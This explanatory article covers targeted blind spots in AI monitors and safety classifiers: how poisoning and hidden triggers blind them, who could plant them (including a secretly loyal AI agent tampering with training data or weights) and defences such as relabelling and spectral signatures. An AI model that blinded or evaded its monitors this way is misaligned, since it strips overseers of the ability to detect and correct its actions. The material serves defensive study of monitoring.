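# Covert targeted blind spots in AI monitors and safety classifiers: how to prevent, detect and contain them

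## What a targeted blind spot in a monitor is

In AI safety, a monitor is any model or filter that judges another system's inputs, outputs or actions and can flag or block them. Companies that offer large language models to the public also run monitors, because determined users can get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A targeted blind spot is a deliberately caused failure that makes a monitor miss a chosen set of harmful inputs while working normally on everything else. The monitor's scores on ordinary tests barely change, so the people who rely on it have little reason to look for the blind spot.

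### Kinds of monitor

The most familiar kind is the content filter. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a paper on text and image filters, describes the usual arrangement, in which a dedicated model checks users' messages and the main model's replies against a list of risks that the operator can adjust, then returns a yes-or-no decision and a risk category. A model that sorts material into harmful and harmless in this way is called a safety classifier. Several are free to download, and most are general models with extra training. The four in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) are MD-Judge, built from Mistral-7B; Aegis, from Llama-3-8B; ShieldGemma-2, from Gemma 2; and Meta's Llama Guard.

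Misuse detectors are built to detect one kind of abuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to detect because an attacker's request looks much like a defender's, and both resemble ordinary programming.

Other monitors watch what AI agents do. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system OpenAI uses to monitor its own coding agents. After a session ends, a language model reviews the agent's tool use and written reasoning and sends suspicious cases to people. The review comes too late to block anything in that session, but a person can still act on the flag.

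Probes are defined by how they work and can do any of these jobs. A probe is a very small classifier whose input is the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal state as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts a probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model. Google's cyberattack detector is a probe.

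### One monitor from start to finish

Anthropic has publicly described two generations of the safety classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in enough detail to trace a classifier's life cycle.

Developers start with a base model, a general model that they fine-tune into a monitor. The current version uses Claude Haiku 4.5. They then write a policy, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. It lists in plain language what the monitor should block and what it should allow. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals.

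The developers then generate labelled examples from the policy automatically. They use a language model without the usual refusal training to write requests across the policy's categories, then harmful and harmless answers to those requests. Further automated steps translate and paraphrase the results and rewrite them as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. The developers also add harmless material so that the monitor does not learn to flag everything.

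Fine-tuning continues the base model's training on these examples, producing a model that scores how likely the material is to be harmful. In the 2025 design, the output classifier gives a new score at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

Somebody has to choose a threshold τ and flag whatever scores above it. In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. The threshold is part of the wrapper, meaning the code, instructions and settings that turn the monitor's score into a decision. In the production version, a probe scores every exchange, and those that score high enough, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to the fine-tuned Haiku model. The wrapper then adds the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. An exchange that the probe scores low never reaches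 the second model, so a fault in the probe can be enough to let a harmful exchange through.

The wrapper can fail even when the model inside it works correctly. In tests of the first version, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on everything. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let the system release up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

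Deployment is the last stage. Anthropic trialed the production version on live traffic through December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

### Miss rate and false alarm rate

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake, and the simplest way to see them is to count. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 1,000 harmful inputs and 10,000 harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
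| Harmful inputs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless inputs | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The miss rate, which papers often call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor fails to flag, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. Choosing a threshold therefore requires judging how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, since nearly all traffic is harmless.

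Once the monitor is live, a developer can check the false alarm rate more easily than the miss rate, because users complain about false alarms but not about misses. The 0.05% flag rate above does not show how much harmful material went unflagged. To measure misses, a developer needs a set of inputs already labelled as harmful, and the result holds only for inputs like those in the set.

### A definition

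Let M be the original monitor and M′ the altered one, and write M(x) = 1 when M flags the input x and 0 when it lets x pass. Let S be a set of harmful inputs that somebody has chosen, most of which M would catch. Then M′ has a targeted blind spot on S if

- the probability that M′(x) = 0, for x drawn from S, is close to 1; and
- the probability that M′(x) = M(x), for x drawn from outside S, is close to 1.

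The definition adapts one given for poisoning in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020). Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model acquires a chosen fault. The paper measures target damage, which is the rise in the error rate inside the chosen group, and collateral damage, which is the rise outside it. A successful attack causes a lot of target damage and little collateral damage.

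Collateral damage is a net figure, though. If an alteration breaks twenty decisions outside S and repairs twenty others, the collateral damage is zero. The second condition above is stricter because it compares decisions one by one. It also requires an M to compare with. In Jagielski and colleagues' work, M is the model that the same training would have produced from clean data, and a defender may never have had that model.

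Why do ordinary tests miss the fault? If a fraction w of the harmful test inputs belongs to S, the overall miss rate is

w × (miss rate in S) + (1 − w) × (miss rate elsewhere).

If 10 of the 1,000 harmful inputs in the table belong to S, and the original monitor caught all ten but the altered monitor misses them all, total misses rise from 50 to 60 and the miss rate rises from 5% to 6%. Testing on a fresh sample of 1,000 harmful inputs would typically move the miss rate by about 0.7 of a percentage point through chance alone, so few people would find the increase suspicious.

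### Two forms

Targeted blind spots come in two forms, and a filter for advertising on a gardening forum will do to illustrate both.

Suppose first that the filter catches all advertisements except those for garden furniture. This is a category blind spot, which is defined by subject. Garden-furniture advertisements get through even when the seller doesn't know that anyone has tampered with the filter. In a safety classifier, the subject might be one class of weapon or one named organisation.

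Now suppose the filter catches advertisements for garden furniture along with all the others, unless the advertisement contains a secret phrase. The phrase is a hidden trigger that only people who know it can use, and a model with such a trigger is called backdoored.

Garden furniture is an ordinary subject, so a tester who includes enough of it will find the blind spot. With a hidden trigger, w is zero in any test set written by people who don't know the trigger. The altered monitor then misses the same 50 inputs as before, and a larger test set of the same kind won't reveal the blind spot either.

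The forms can overlap. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) separates triggers that an attacker must add to an input from "semantic" ones that already occur in some unaltered inputs. Its example is a model that rates every review containing a certain name as positive, and a name is both a string of letters and a subject. The practical question is whether ordinary inputs contain the feature, because if they do, a tester has some chance of finding it. The paper adds that such inputs must be a small fraction of the total, since a model cannot give two different answers to the same inputs and still do its main job well.

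### Faults that resemble a blind spot

Monitors fail in other ways too. The following table sorts the main ones by what an attacker has to change.

| Failure | Attacker alters the monitor | Attacker alters the input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | No | No |
| Input crafted at run time | No | Yes |
| Category blind spot | Yes | No |
| Hidden trigger | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary error can be serious yet confined to one kind of input. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones. This weakness arose because training on long texts is expensive.

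Jailbreaks and adversarial examples are inputs crafted at run time to exploit a monitor that nobody has tampered with. For example, people got past the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers by splitting a request into pieces and scattering them through innocent-looking text. Adversarial examples are inputs with small, calculated changes that make a classifier go wrong. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes them as "bugs in non-malicious models". The comparison fits because anyone with access to the system can look for them, and the developer can train against those that are found. A backdoor, by contrast, is a fault that the person who planted it already knows about and doesn't want to report.

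General degradation also alters the monitor, but it worsens performance across the board, so the usual tests expose it. Those tests can also expose a narrower fault. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack that made a classifier get one whole class wrong 99% of the time, and point out that a validation set, the examples held back for checking, would have revealed it. A blind spot stays hidden only while S is rare or absent in the tests.

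### Weaknesses that nobody planted

The definition so far requires that someone chose S. Models also develop the same kind of fault without anyone planting it, and researchers call these faults natural trojans or natural backdoors.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 models trained normally on clean data and searched them for triggers. They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to a film review flipped one classifier's verdict on 90% of the test reviews. The main cause of the triggers was the make-up of the training data.

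Natural weaknesses can depend on a subject or a circumstance as well as a word. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, gives the example of a model that labels buildings in aerial photographs. Schools tend to have soccer fields and military bases mostly do not, so the model may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An adversary who knew this could build a soccer field on a base to make the model label it a school. The programme's researchers also trained a real model on satellite images and checked whether its error rate on a given type of site changed with incidental facts such as the weather or the time of day. For military facilities, images taken between eight and nine in the morning gave markedly different results from the rest.

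The evidence is mixed on whether planted triggers are stronger than natural ones. Reese and colleagues searched clean image classifiers for small patches that would act as triggers, and found them less reliable than the programme's planted triggers, which worked almost every time. Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made a clean model mislabel about 94% of images. The first search was limited to patches resembling the planted ones, and many of its models had been hardened against adversarial examples. A trigger's strength is therefore a poor guide to whether it was planted. A natural weakness can also hide a planted one. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of scanning methods, includes a safety classifier so fragile that 97% of random candidate triggers flipped its verdict, so the planted trigger no longer stood out.

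A defender who finds a blind spot may not be able to tell whether someone planted it. Reese and colleagues observe that when a network consistently gets one category wrong, the cause may be a trojan or just bad training. They prefer to call the innocent cases "natural vulnerabilities", since "trojan" implies intent. Detectors have the same difficulty. In nine of the programme's first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as trojaned by at least half of the competing teams, and the researchers could not establish whether those models had real weaknesses or were merely confusing.

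A targeted blind spot is deliberate by definition, but testing a monitor's behaviour cannot show whether a blind spot was deliberate. That requires other evidence, such as records of who changed the training data or the model, and when. Developers need not wait for this evidence before repairing a blind spot, because an attacker can exploit an accidental one just as well as a planted one.

### Where the idea came from

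The earliest targets were simpler monitors, namely spam filters and network intrusion detectors. In the 2000s, researchers showed that attackers could slip bad examples into these systems' training data to make them block legitimate traffic or let attacks through.

Gu and colleagues brought the idea to modern neural networks in 2017, with a road-sign classifier that labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point. They formally defined two goals for the attacker. The model must reach the accuracy the customer requires on the customer's own validation data, and it must give different answers from an honestly trained model whenever the trigger is present. Part of the fault remained after they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs.

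In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues created targeted blind spots without the sticker. In one of their experiments, the poisoned model got 74% of a chosen group of everyday images wrong and performed about as well as the clean model on the rest. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that groups vary widely in how susceptible they are, even within a single standard dataset, so a result for one group does not carry over to another.

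For some years, most of this work dealt with road signs, photographs and film reviews. It returned to monitors with *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which showed that tampering with fine-tuning data can backdoor a safety classifier of the kind Anthropic uses.

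## Who could blind a monitor, and what the evidence shows

Bowers and colleagues considered an attacker with permission to change a classifier's training data, who could be an employee or a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Other attackers have different access, and what each could do depends on whether they can reach the monitor's training data, its wrapper, or its weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

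| Attacker | Access needed | What they could change | What they would gain | Trace they would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | An account, and a monitor that its developer retrains on reported attacks | A little of the training data | A way past the monitor for their own requests | The text they submitted, in the developer's logs |
| Supplier of a model or dataset | Control of a file or web page that the developer downloads | Training data or weights | A way past every monitor built from it | The published file and the account that uploaded it |
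| Insider | Permission to edit data, weights or code | Data, weights and wrapper | A private way past the monitor, to use or to sell | Edit histories and access logs |
| AI agent that does training work | Whatever permissions the developer gives it | Data, weights and wrapper, within those permissions | Freedom for itself, later models or a hidden sponsor to act unflagged | Edit histories, and a log of its commands if the developer keeps one |

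Outside users have the least access. Most can only craft inputs at run time, which doesn't change the monitor. But some developers retrain their classifiers on attacks that got through. They have a language model write variations on a newly discovered jailbreak, then add these to the training data so that the classifier will catch similar attempts. Anthropic's safeguards include a process of this kind. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who only submits jailbreaks to such a process can plant a hidden trigger in the updated classifier. The attacker does have to give the poisoned text to the developer, who can keep it.

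Suppliers matter because few developers build a monitor from scratch, and a company that downloads a model also gets any fault in it. Someone other than the original maker could also alter a genuine classifier and publish it under a similar name. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents planted hidden triggers in image-moderation models by editing their weights directly. An attacker who can delegate the work like this needs access more than expertise. However, an agent that inspected the weights flagged every altered model.

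An insider may be able to reach every part of a monitor. Bowers and colleagues point out that an employee could write an exception into the wrapper's code, but might prefer poisoning the training data, because a few wrong labels are hard to spot and a company may have no standard procedure for reviewing its data. In their experiments, about 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier at every training-set size they tried. They suggest that companies restrict access to the fine-tuning data.

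An AI agent that prepares training data or runs fine-tuning jobs needs much the same permissions as an employee. Researchers worry most about a secretly loyal AI, which the essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* defines as one that covertly pursues goals for a specific actor while appearing to operate normally. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which ties a fixed behaviour to a fixed trigger, a secretly loyal AI would work out case by case which actions help that actor.

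The essay also explains why such an AI would interfere with training. The model in use today probably won't be the one in use when the stakes are highest, so the loyalty has to pass to later models. The AI can arrange that only through the development process, for instance by changing training data, weights or the written rules that shape a model's behaviour. Developers can therefore concentrate their monitoring there. But if the AI has already partly succeeded, the monitors at those points may be compromised.

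### How many poisoned examples it takes

Language models are first trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier experiments on poisoning this text assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. If poisoning does require a fixed share, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and 0.1% of it soon becomes more than anyone could plausibly plant.

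Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 set-ups, or 72 models in total.

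The poisoned documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the writing had noticeably broken down. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

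Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The last column of this table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if every model had to be poisoned with the same percentage of its training data that worked on the smallest model.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
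| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The number of documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show that with 250 documents, the fault appeared latest and was weakest in the smallest model, while with 500, all four model sizes behaved almost alike.

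Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poison by clean text. That can't fully explain why the poison still works, because the number of poisoned documents also determined the outcome when they changed the amount of text and kept the model the same size. Another likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't teach the model a different response to the trigger.

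They then taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the share of poisoned examples in the training data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, whatever their share. The model needed somewhat more of them when many were in the same batch (the examples it processes before each adjustment of its weights). The researchers suspect that learning the fault takes a certain number of separate adjustments.

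The count matters to a defender because adding clean data makes the poisoned examples harder to find without weakening the backdoor. Suppose a training set contains 50 poisoned examples and a reviewer reads 500 examples at random. If the set has 5,000 examples in total, the reviewer can expect to come across five poisoned ones. If it has 50,000, the reviewer has about a 40% chance of coming across at least one.

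Monitors get their special skill from fine-tuning, and the pattern held there too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. Increasing the total from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 were enough at every size. The researchers also fitted equations in which a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about three to five, but they warn that other equations would fit nearly as well.

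The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make an AI agent take a hidden action when a trigger appeared. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. A monitor's verdict is often a single yes or no, which may be why a few dozen examples were enough for Bowers and colleagues. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a general loyalty would take far more data than a simple backdoor, since the model has to learn whom it serves and what would help them in new situations. If both points are right, an attacker may need less poisoned data to blind the monitor than to corrupt the model it watches.

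### How far the figure of 250 carries

Gibberish is an easy fault to teach and does little harm. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. But when they trained their German-switching models on examples that contradicted the fault, the backdoor weakened sharply in one model and almost disappeared in another.

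A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), had more worrying results. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text, aiming to make the model run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They then trained each model on clean data in several stages to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt ran the attacker's command. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the attack on the largest model (4 billion parameters) succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the more effective trigger, the success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

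That 0.1% was 100 million tokens, about 240 times the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005%, close to the amount in those 250 documents, the largest model's success rate was still above zero. So a backdoor can survive clean training, but the 250-document figure doesn't apply to a complex behaviour.

Neither experiment involved a safety classifier. Bowers and colleagues poisoned only the fine-tuning data and left the poisoning of pretraining data to later work. We therefore don't yet know whether a fault planted in a base model survives the fine-tuning that turns it into a monitor. This question is pressing where a monitor and the model it watches share a base model.

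Anthropic thinks the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting any particular text into a company's training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. Anthropic also thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a method. This advantage helps only if the developer keeps the data and inspects it.

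### Would an attacker choose a category or a trigger?

Some researchers argue that a category blind spot would do little to help a secretly loyal AI. Suppose an AI agent secretly serves a certain company, and someone has made its monitor miss anything to do with that company. To help the company, the agent might copy confidential files, weaken a security setting or slip a flaw into some code. None of these actions need mention the company, and they rarely reveal the agent's motive, so the blind spot would not hide them. The monitor could still flag them as misconduct without knowing who benefits.

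To protect such an agent, the monitor would have to miss most kinds of serious misconduct. Basic testing would reveal this fault, because nearly all the harmful test inputs would fall inside the blind spot. A hidden trigger avoids this problem, because the monitor catches everything until the agent includes the trigger in its output. A monitor that was also loyal would still need a signal to tell its ally's misconduct from anyone else's.

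I find no gap in this argument for agents with broad aims, but it depends on the aim being broad.

 

Misuse filters are different, because a person who wants help with one class of weapon needs the filter to miss only that class. With a category blind spot, nobody has to pass a secret phrase to accomplices, and the logs contain no odd string for an investigator to notice. But the blind spot works for everyone, including testers and rival criminals who come across it by chance.

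A blind spot is easier to hide in a filter that covers more subjects. If a filter covers a hundred subjects equally and has a blind spot for one, its miss rate rises from 5% to about 6%, as in the earlier example. Many filters for dangerous material are much narrower, and the main experiments by Bowers and colleagues used a classifier for biological harm alone. If a filter covers only ten kinds of harm equally and has a blind spot for one, its miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, which somebody should notice. An attacker would then do better to target a category that the test set hardly includes, or to use a hidden trigger. A trigger is easy to use against a misuse filter because users write their own requests.

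So the argument holds for a loyal agent but only partly for misuse. The experiments don't show whether real attackers would choose triggers or categories. The 2026 studies of safety classifiers described above all used hidden triggers to cause misses, so they show that triggers work but don't rule out categories. Jagielski and colleagues had already confined a fault to a chosen group of images without any trigger, so a defender has reason to test for both.

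### Real cases and the antivirus precedent

None of these studies reports a deliberate blind spot in an AI monitor that a company was using. Bowers and colleagues describe their threat model as hypothetical. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because a successful blind spot would be hard to notice. The evidence comes from experiments, so it doesn't show how often anyone has tried to create one.

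An antivirus scanner is a monitor for programs, and in November 2001 antivirus makers faced a public dispute over whether they would leave a gap for the police. News organisations had reported that the FBI was developing Magic Lantern, a program that would secretly install itself on a suspect's computer and record every keystroke. The Associated Press then reported that McAfee had contacted the FBI to make sure its scanner would not detect the program. McAfee denied any contact in either direction and added that it would comply with all US laws, in a reply that the journalist Declan McCullagh published on his mailing list (McCullagh, 2001, *McAfee replies -- by denying any FBI contacts of any sort*). The legal news site Out-Law reported that critics found the denial narrow.

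Symantec went further, according to *Symantec pledges to acquiese to FBI backdoor demands* (McCullagh, 2001). Its chief antivirus researcher, Eric Chien, said the company would not detect such a tool if only the FBI controlled and used it, but would detect modified versions used by hackers. Chien was describing a category blind spot that covers a single program.

Within two weeks the company had changed its position. *Symantec, McAfee backpedal furiously on espionage enabled-software* (McCullagh, 2001) reproduces a Reuters report in which Symantec and McAfee's parent company, Network Associates, said they had no intention of voluntarily modifying their products for the FBI. Trend Micro and Sophos made similar statements, and all four said they had had no contact with the government on the matter. The word "voluntarily" left open what they would do under a court order. The public record contains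 one statement of willingness and a disputed report of an approach to the FBI, but no proof that any antivirus maker created the gap.

The makers also had a practical objection. In Route Fifty (2002), one of them said it could not know whether the FBI had written a given program, or whether a third party had since taken it over. Sophos repeated the point to The Register (2008) when police spyware raised the question again. A monitor watching a loyal agent has the same limitation, because the behaviour of a keylogger or an agent doesn't show whose interests it serves. Makers could still exempt one exact file, as Chien had proposed, but they would need a description of it, and the exemption would cover anyone who obtained a copy.

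In 2013, after revelations about US surveillance, a group of security experts asked antivirus companies whether they ignored malware at a government's request. Schneier on Security's *How Antivirus Companies Handle State-Sponsored Malware* (2013) lists the six that had replied by then: ESET, F-Secure, Norman Shark, Kaspersky, Panda and Trend Micro. Symantec and McAfee were not among the six. All six said they had never received such a request and would refuse one. The post acknowledges that the companies could be lying, and says that antivirus makers had previously ignored malware from corporations.

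It doubted that governments had arranged such gaps, mainly because competition could expose them. A government might pressure companies at home, but Russian, Finnish and Czech competitors would still detect the same program, and a customer could compare the results. AI monitors usually lack this check. The conversations and agent sessions they judge are private, so an outsider can't run a competing monitor on the same material to see what the first one missed.

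## Protecting and checking the data a monitor learns from

Outsiders can't see the conversations a monitor judges, but its developer can inspect the examples it learned from. To protect those examples, and to find any that someone has already tampered with, a developer can work through six steps:

1. Restrict who can add, edit or delete training examples.
2. Record every change, with its author, date and reason.
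3. Require a second person to approve any change to a label.
4. Have an independent model label the whole dataset again.
5. Read the examples where the new label differs from the old one.
6. Search the rest for statistical outliers.

### Controlling changes

Many people who work on a monitor need to read its training data, but few need to change it. AI agents should have limited permissions too, so an agent that writes examples should not also be able to approve them. Bowers and colleagues did not test how much restricting access helps, and they left the study of review through version control to later work. Version control is software that keeps every past version of a file and shows who changed what. The case for the first three steps therefore rests on ordinary security practice, not on experiments with monitors.

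The record should cover deletions, because relabelling can't find examples that have been removed. Every example in the final training set should trace back to a generation run or a named person. The record makes it possible to count any that don't, and someone should have to explain them. People who can edit the data should not be able to edit the record, and signing each version helps enforce this.

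Having a second person approve every label change would be slow, but changes from harmful to harmless should be rare enough for that person to check each one closely. When a developer generates examples automatically, each label comes from the instruction that produced the example, so a request written to break a rule starts out labelled harmful. New examples that someone adds by hand need the same approval, because Bowers and colleagues added mislabelled examples without changing the existing ones.

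### How much random reading finds

A developer may already read some of the data at random. Suppose a dataset of N examples contains k bad ones, and a reviewer reads n of the N. Each bad example has a chance n/N of being in the sample, so the chance of coming across at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

The largest training set in Bowers and colleagues' main experiments had about 33,000 examples, and about 32 bad ones were enough for a backdoor. A reviewer who recognises bad examples on sight would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one by reading 1,000 examples at random, and about a 95% chance by reading 3,000. The table also gives the chances for a reviewer who recognises only half of the bad examples, or who reads only examples labelled harmless. The last column is for a dataset in which half the examples, including all the bad ones, are labelled harmless, and a reviewer who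 recognises every bad one.

| Examples read | Recognises every bad example | Recognises half of them | Reads only examples labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 77% | 99.8% |

A reviewer with no training in biology would struggle to pick out a dangerous question in Bowers and colleagues' data. The system that generated the data included harmless questions full of pathogen names and laboratory terms, so that the classifier would not treat technical language as a sign of harm.

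### Relabelling everything

A model can check the labels on all 33,000 examples. Suppose it disagrees with 90% of the bad labels and, through its own mistakes or because a case is borderline, with 2% of the good ones. That gives about 690 disagreements, 29 of them on bad labels. A person who reviews those 690 examples will see nearly all the bad labels, whereas a random sample of 690 would contain fewer than one on average. These rates are illustrative, but a developer can measure the real ones by putting known wrong labels into a copy of the dataset and counting how many the model disagrees with.

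The relabelling model has to be independent of the monitor. An earlier version of the same monitor may have learned from the same bad examples, and would then give them the same labels. A model from another supplier, working from the written policy, is a better choice.

The most useful thing a reviewer can look for in the disagreements is a shared feature. Honest disagreements tend to be scattered across borderline cases, while planted examples may share a subject, a phrase, an author or a date. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) poisoned a set of film reviews with a fixed phrase and summarised the main topics of a suspect group of 479 negative reviews. The planted phrase came first in the summary, next to words like "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. Once a reviewer finds one bad example,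 it makes sense to search the whole dataset for the same feature and check everything else that example's author changed.

The developer can then delete the bad examples and retrain from scratch, or correct their labels and continue training. Chen and colleagues poisoned a third of the training data for a handwritten-digit classifier, then corrected the labels and continued training. The error rate on a test set that included the trigger fell from about a third to under 2% for every digit, and the continued training took 14 passes through the data, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch.

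### What dataset monitors have caught

A dataset monitor is a model that reads training examples and rates how suspicious they are. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested one on data that taught chat models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture, from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning).

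| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected among the 100 | Rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The last column shows precision, the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned, not the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor caught. The three samples together should contain about 22 poisoned conversations. Nine got the top rating, so the monitor probably gave more than half of them a lower one. The counts are so small that one out of three is compatible with a true precision anywhere from 6% to 79%.

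Precision falls here mostly because poisoned examples are rarer. The monitor gave the top rating to two clean conversations in every sample, or about 2% of the clean ones. If the same rates held for a dataset of 33,000 examples, 32 of them poisoned, it would flag about 13 poisoned examples and 700 clean ones, which is few enough for a person to read.

A monitor screening a safety classifier's training data would also have to judge whether each example's label is right, rather than how concerning the example is. Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations were openly extreme and stood out from ordinary chat, but a classifier's training set is meant to contain many harmful requests, so screening for concerning content would flag much of it.

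Even so, reading the data worked better than questioning the trained models. Lamerton and Roger tried five scripted methods for getting the models to reveal their loyalty, and none succeeded unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. They warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write data that gets past a dataset monitor. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, showed that training data can look harmless to such a monitor and still teach a small research model misaligned behaviour.

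### Spectral signatures

Statistical methods look for poison in how the trained model represents each example internally, so they can pick up a pattern that a reader would miss. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed one of the best known. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label, and record the model's activations for each example x at a late layer. Call this list of numbers R(x).
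3. Centre the lists by subtracting their average, R̄, from each.
4. Find the top singular vector, v, which is the direction in which the centred lists vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch. Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many as the largest number they thought could be poisoned.

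A model that has learned a backdoor relies on the trigger to decide, so it tends to amplify the trigger internally. The activations of poisoned examples then differ from those of clean ones, and the direction separating the two groups becomes the direction of greatest variation. The same calculation on raw images produced a signal too weak to detect, so the activations are essential.

The tests used small photographs, with 5,000 clean images per label plus poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of that number. In many runs, the method removed every poisoned image. In one of the worst runs, it left 57 out of 250, but retraining still cut the backdoor's success rate from 74% to 2%.

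The mathematics suggests that much smaller amounts of poison are harder to find. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within the clean group and within the poisoned group, in any direction. The method is guaranteed to separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6σ² / ε.

For the guarantee to hold at a poisoned share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. With 32 bad examples among 16,500 labelled harmless, the distance must be about 56σ. The 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method can succeed without the guarantee, but a smaller ε does require a larger distance. The poison adds roughly ε times the squared distance to the variation along the line between the groups, and if that addition is small, v will point at some ordinary difference instead. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code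 Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process computer code, reports that every attack tested worked with only 1% of the data poisoned, so such small shares matter in practice.

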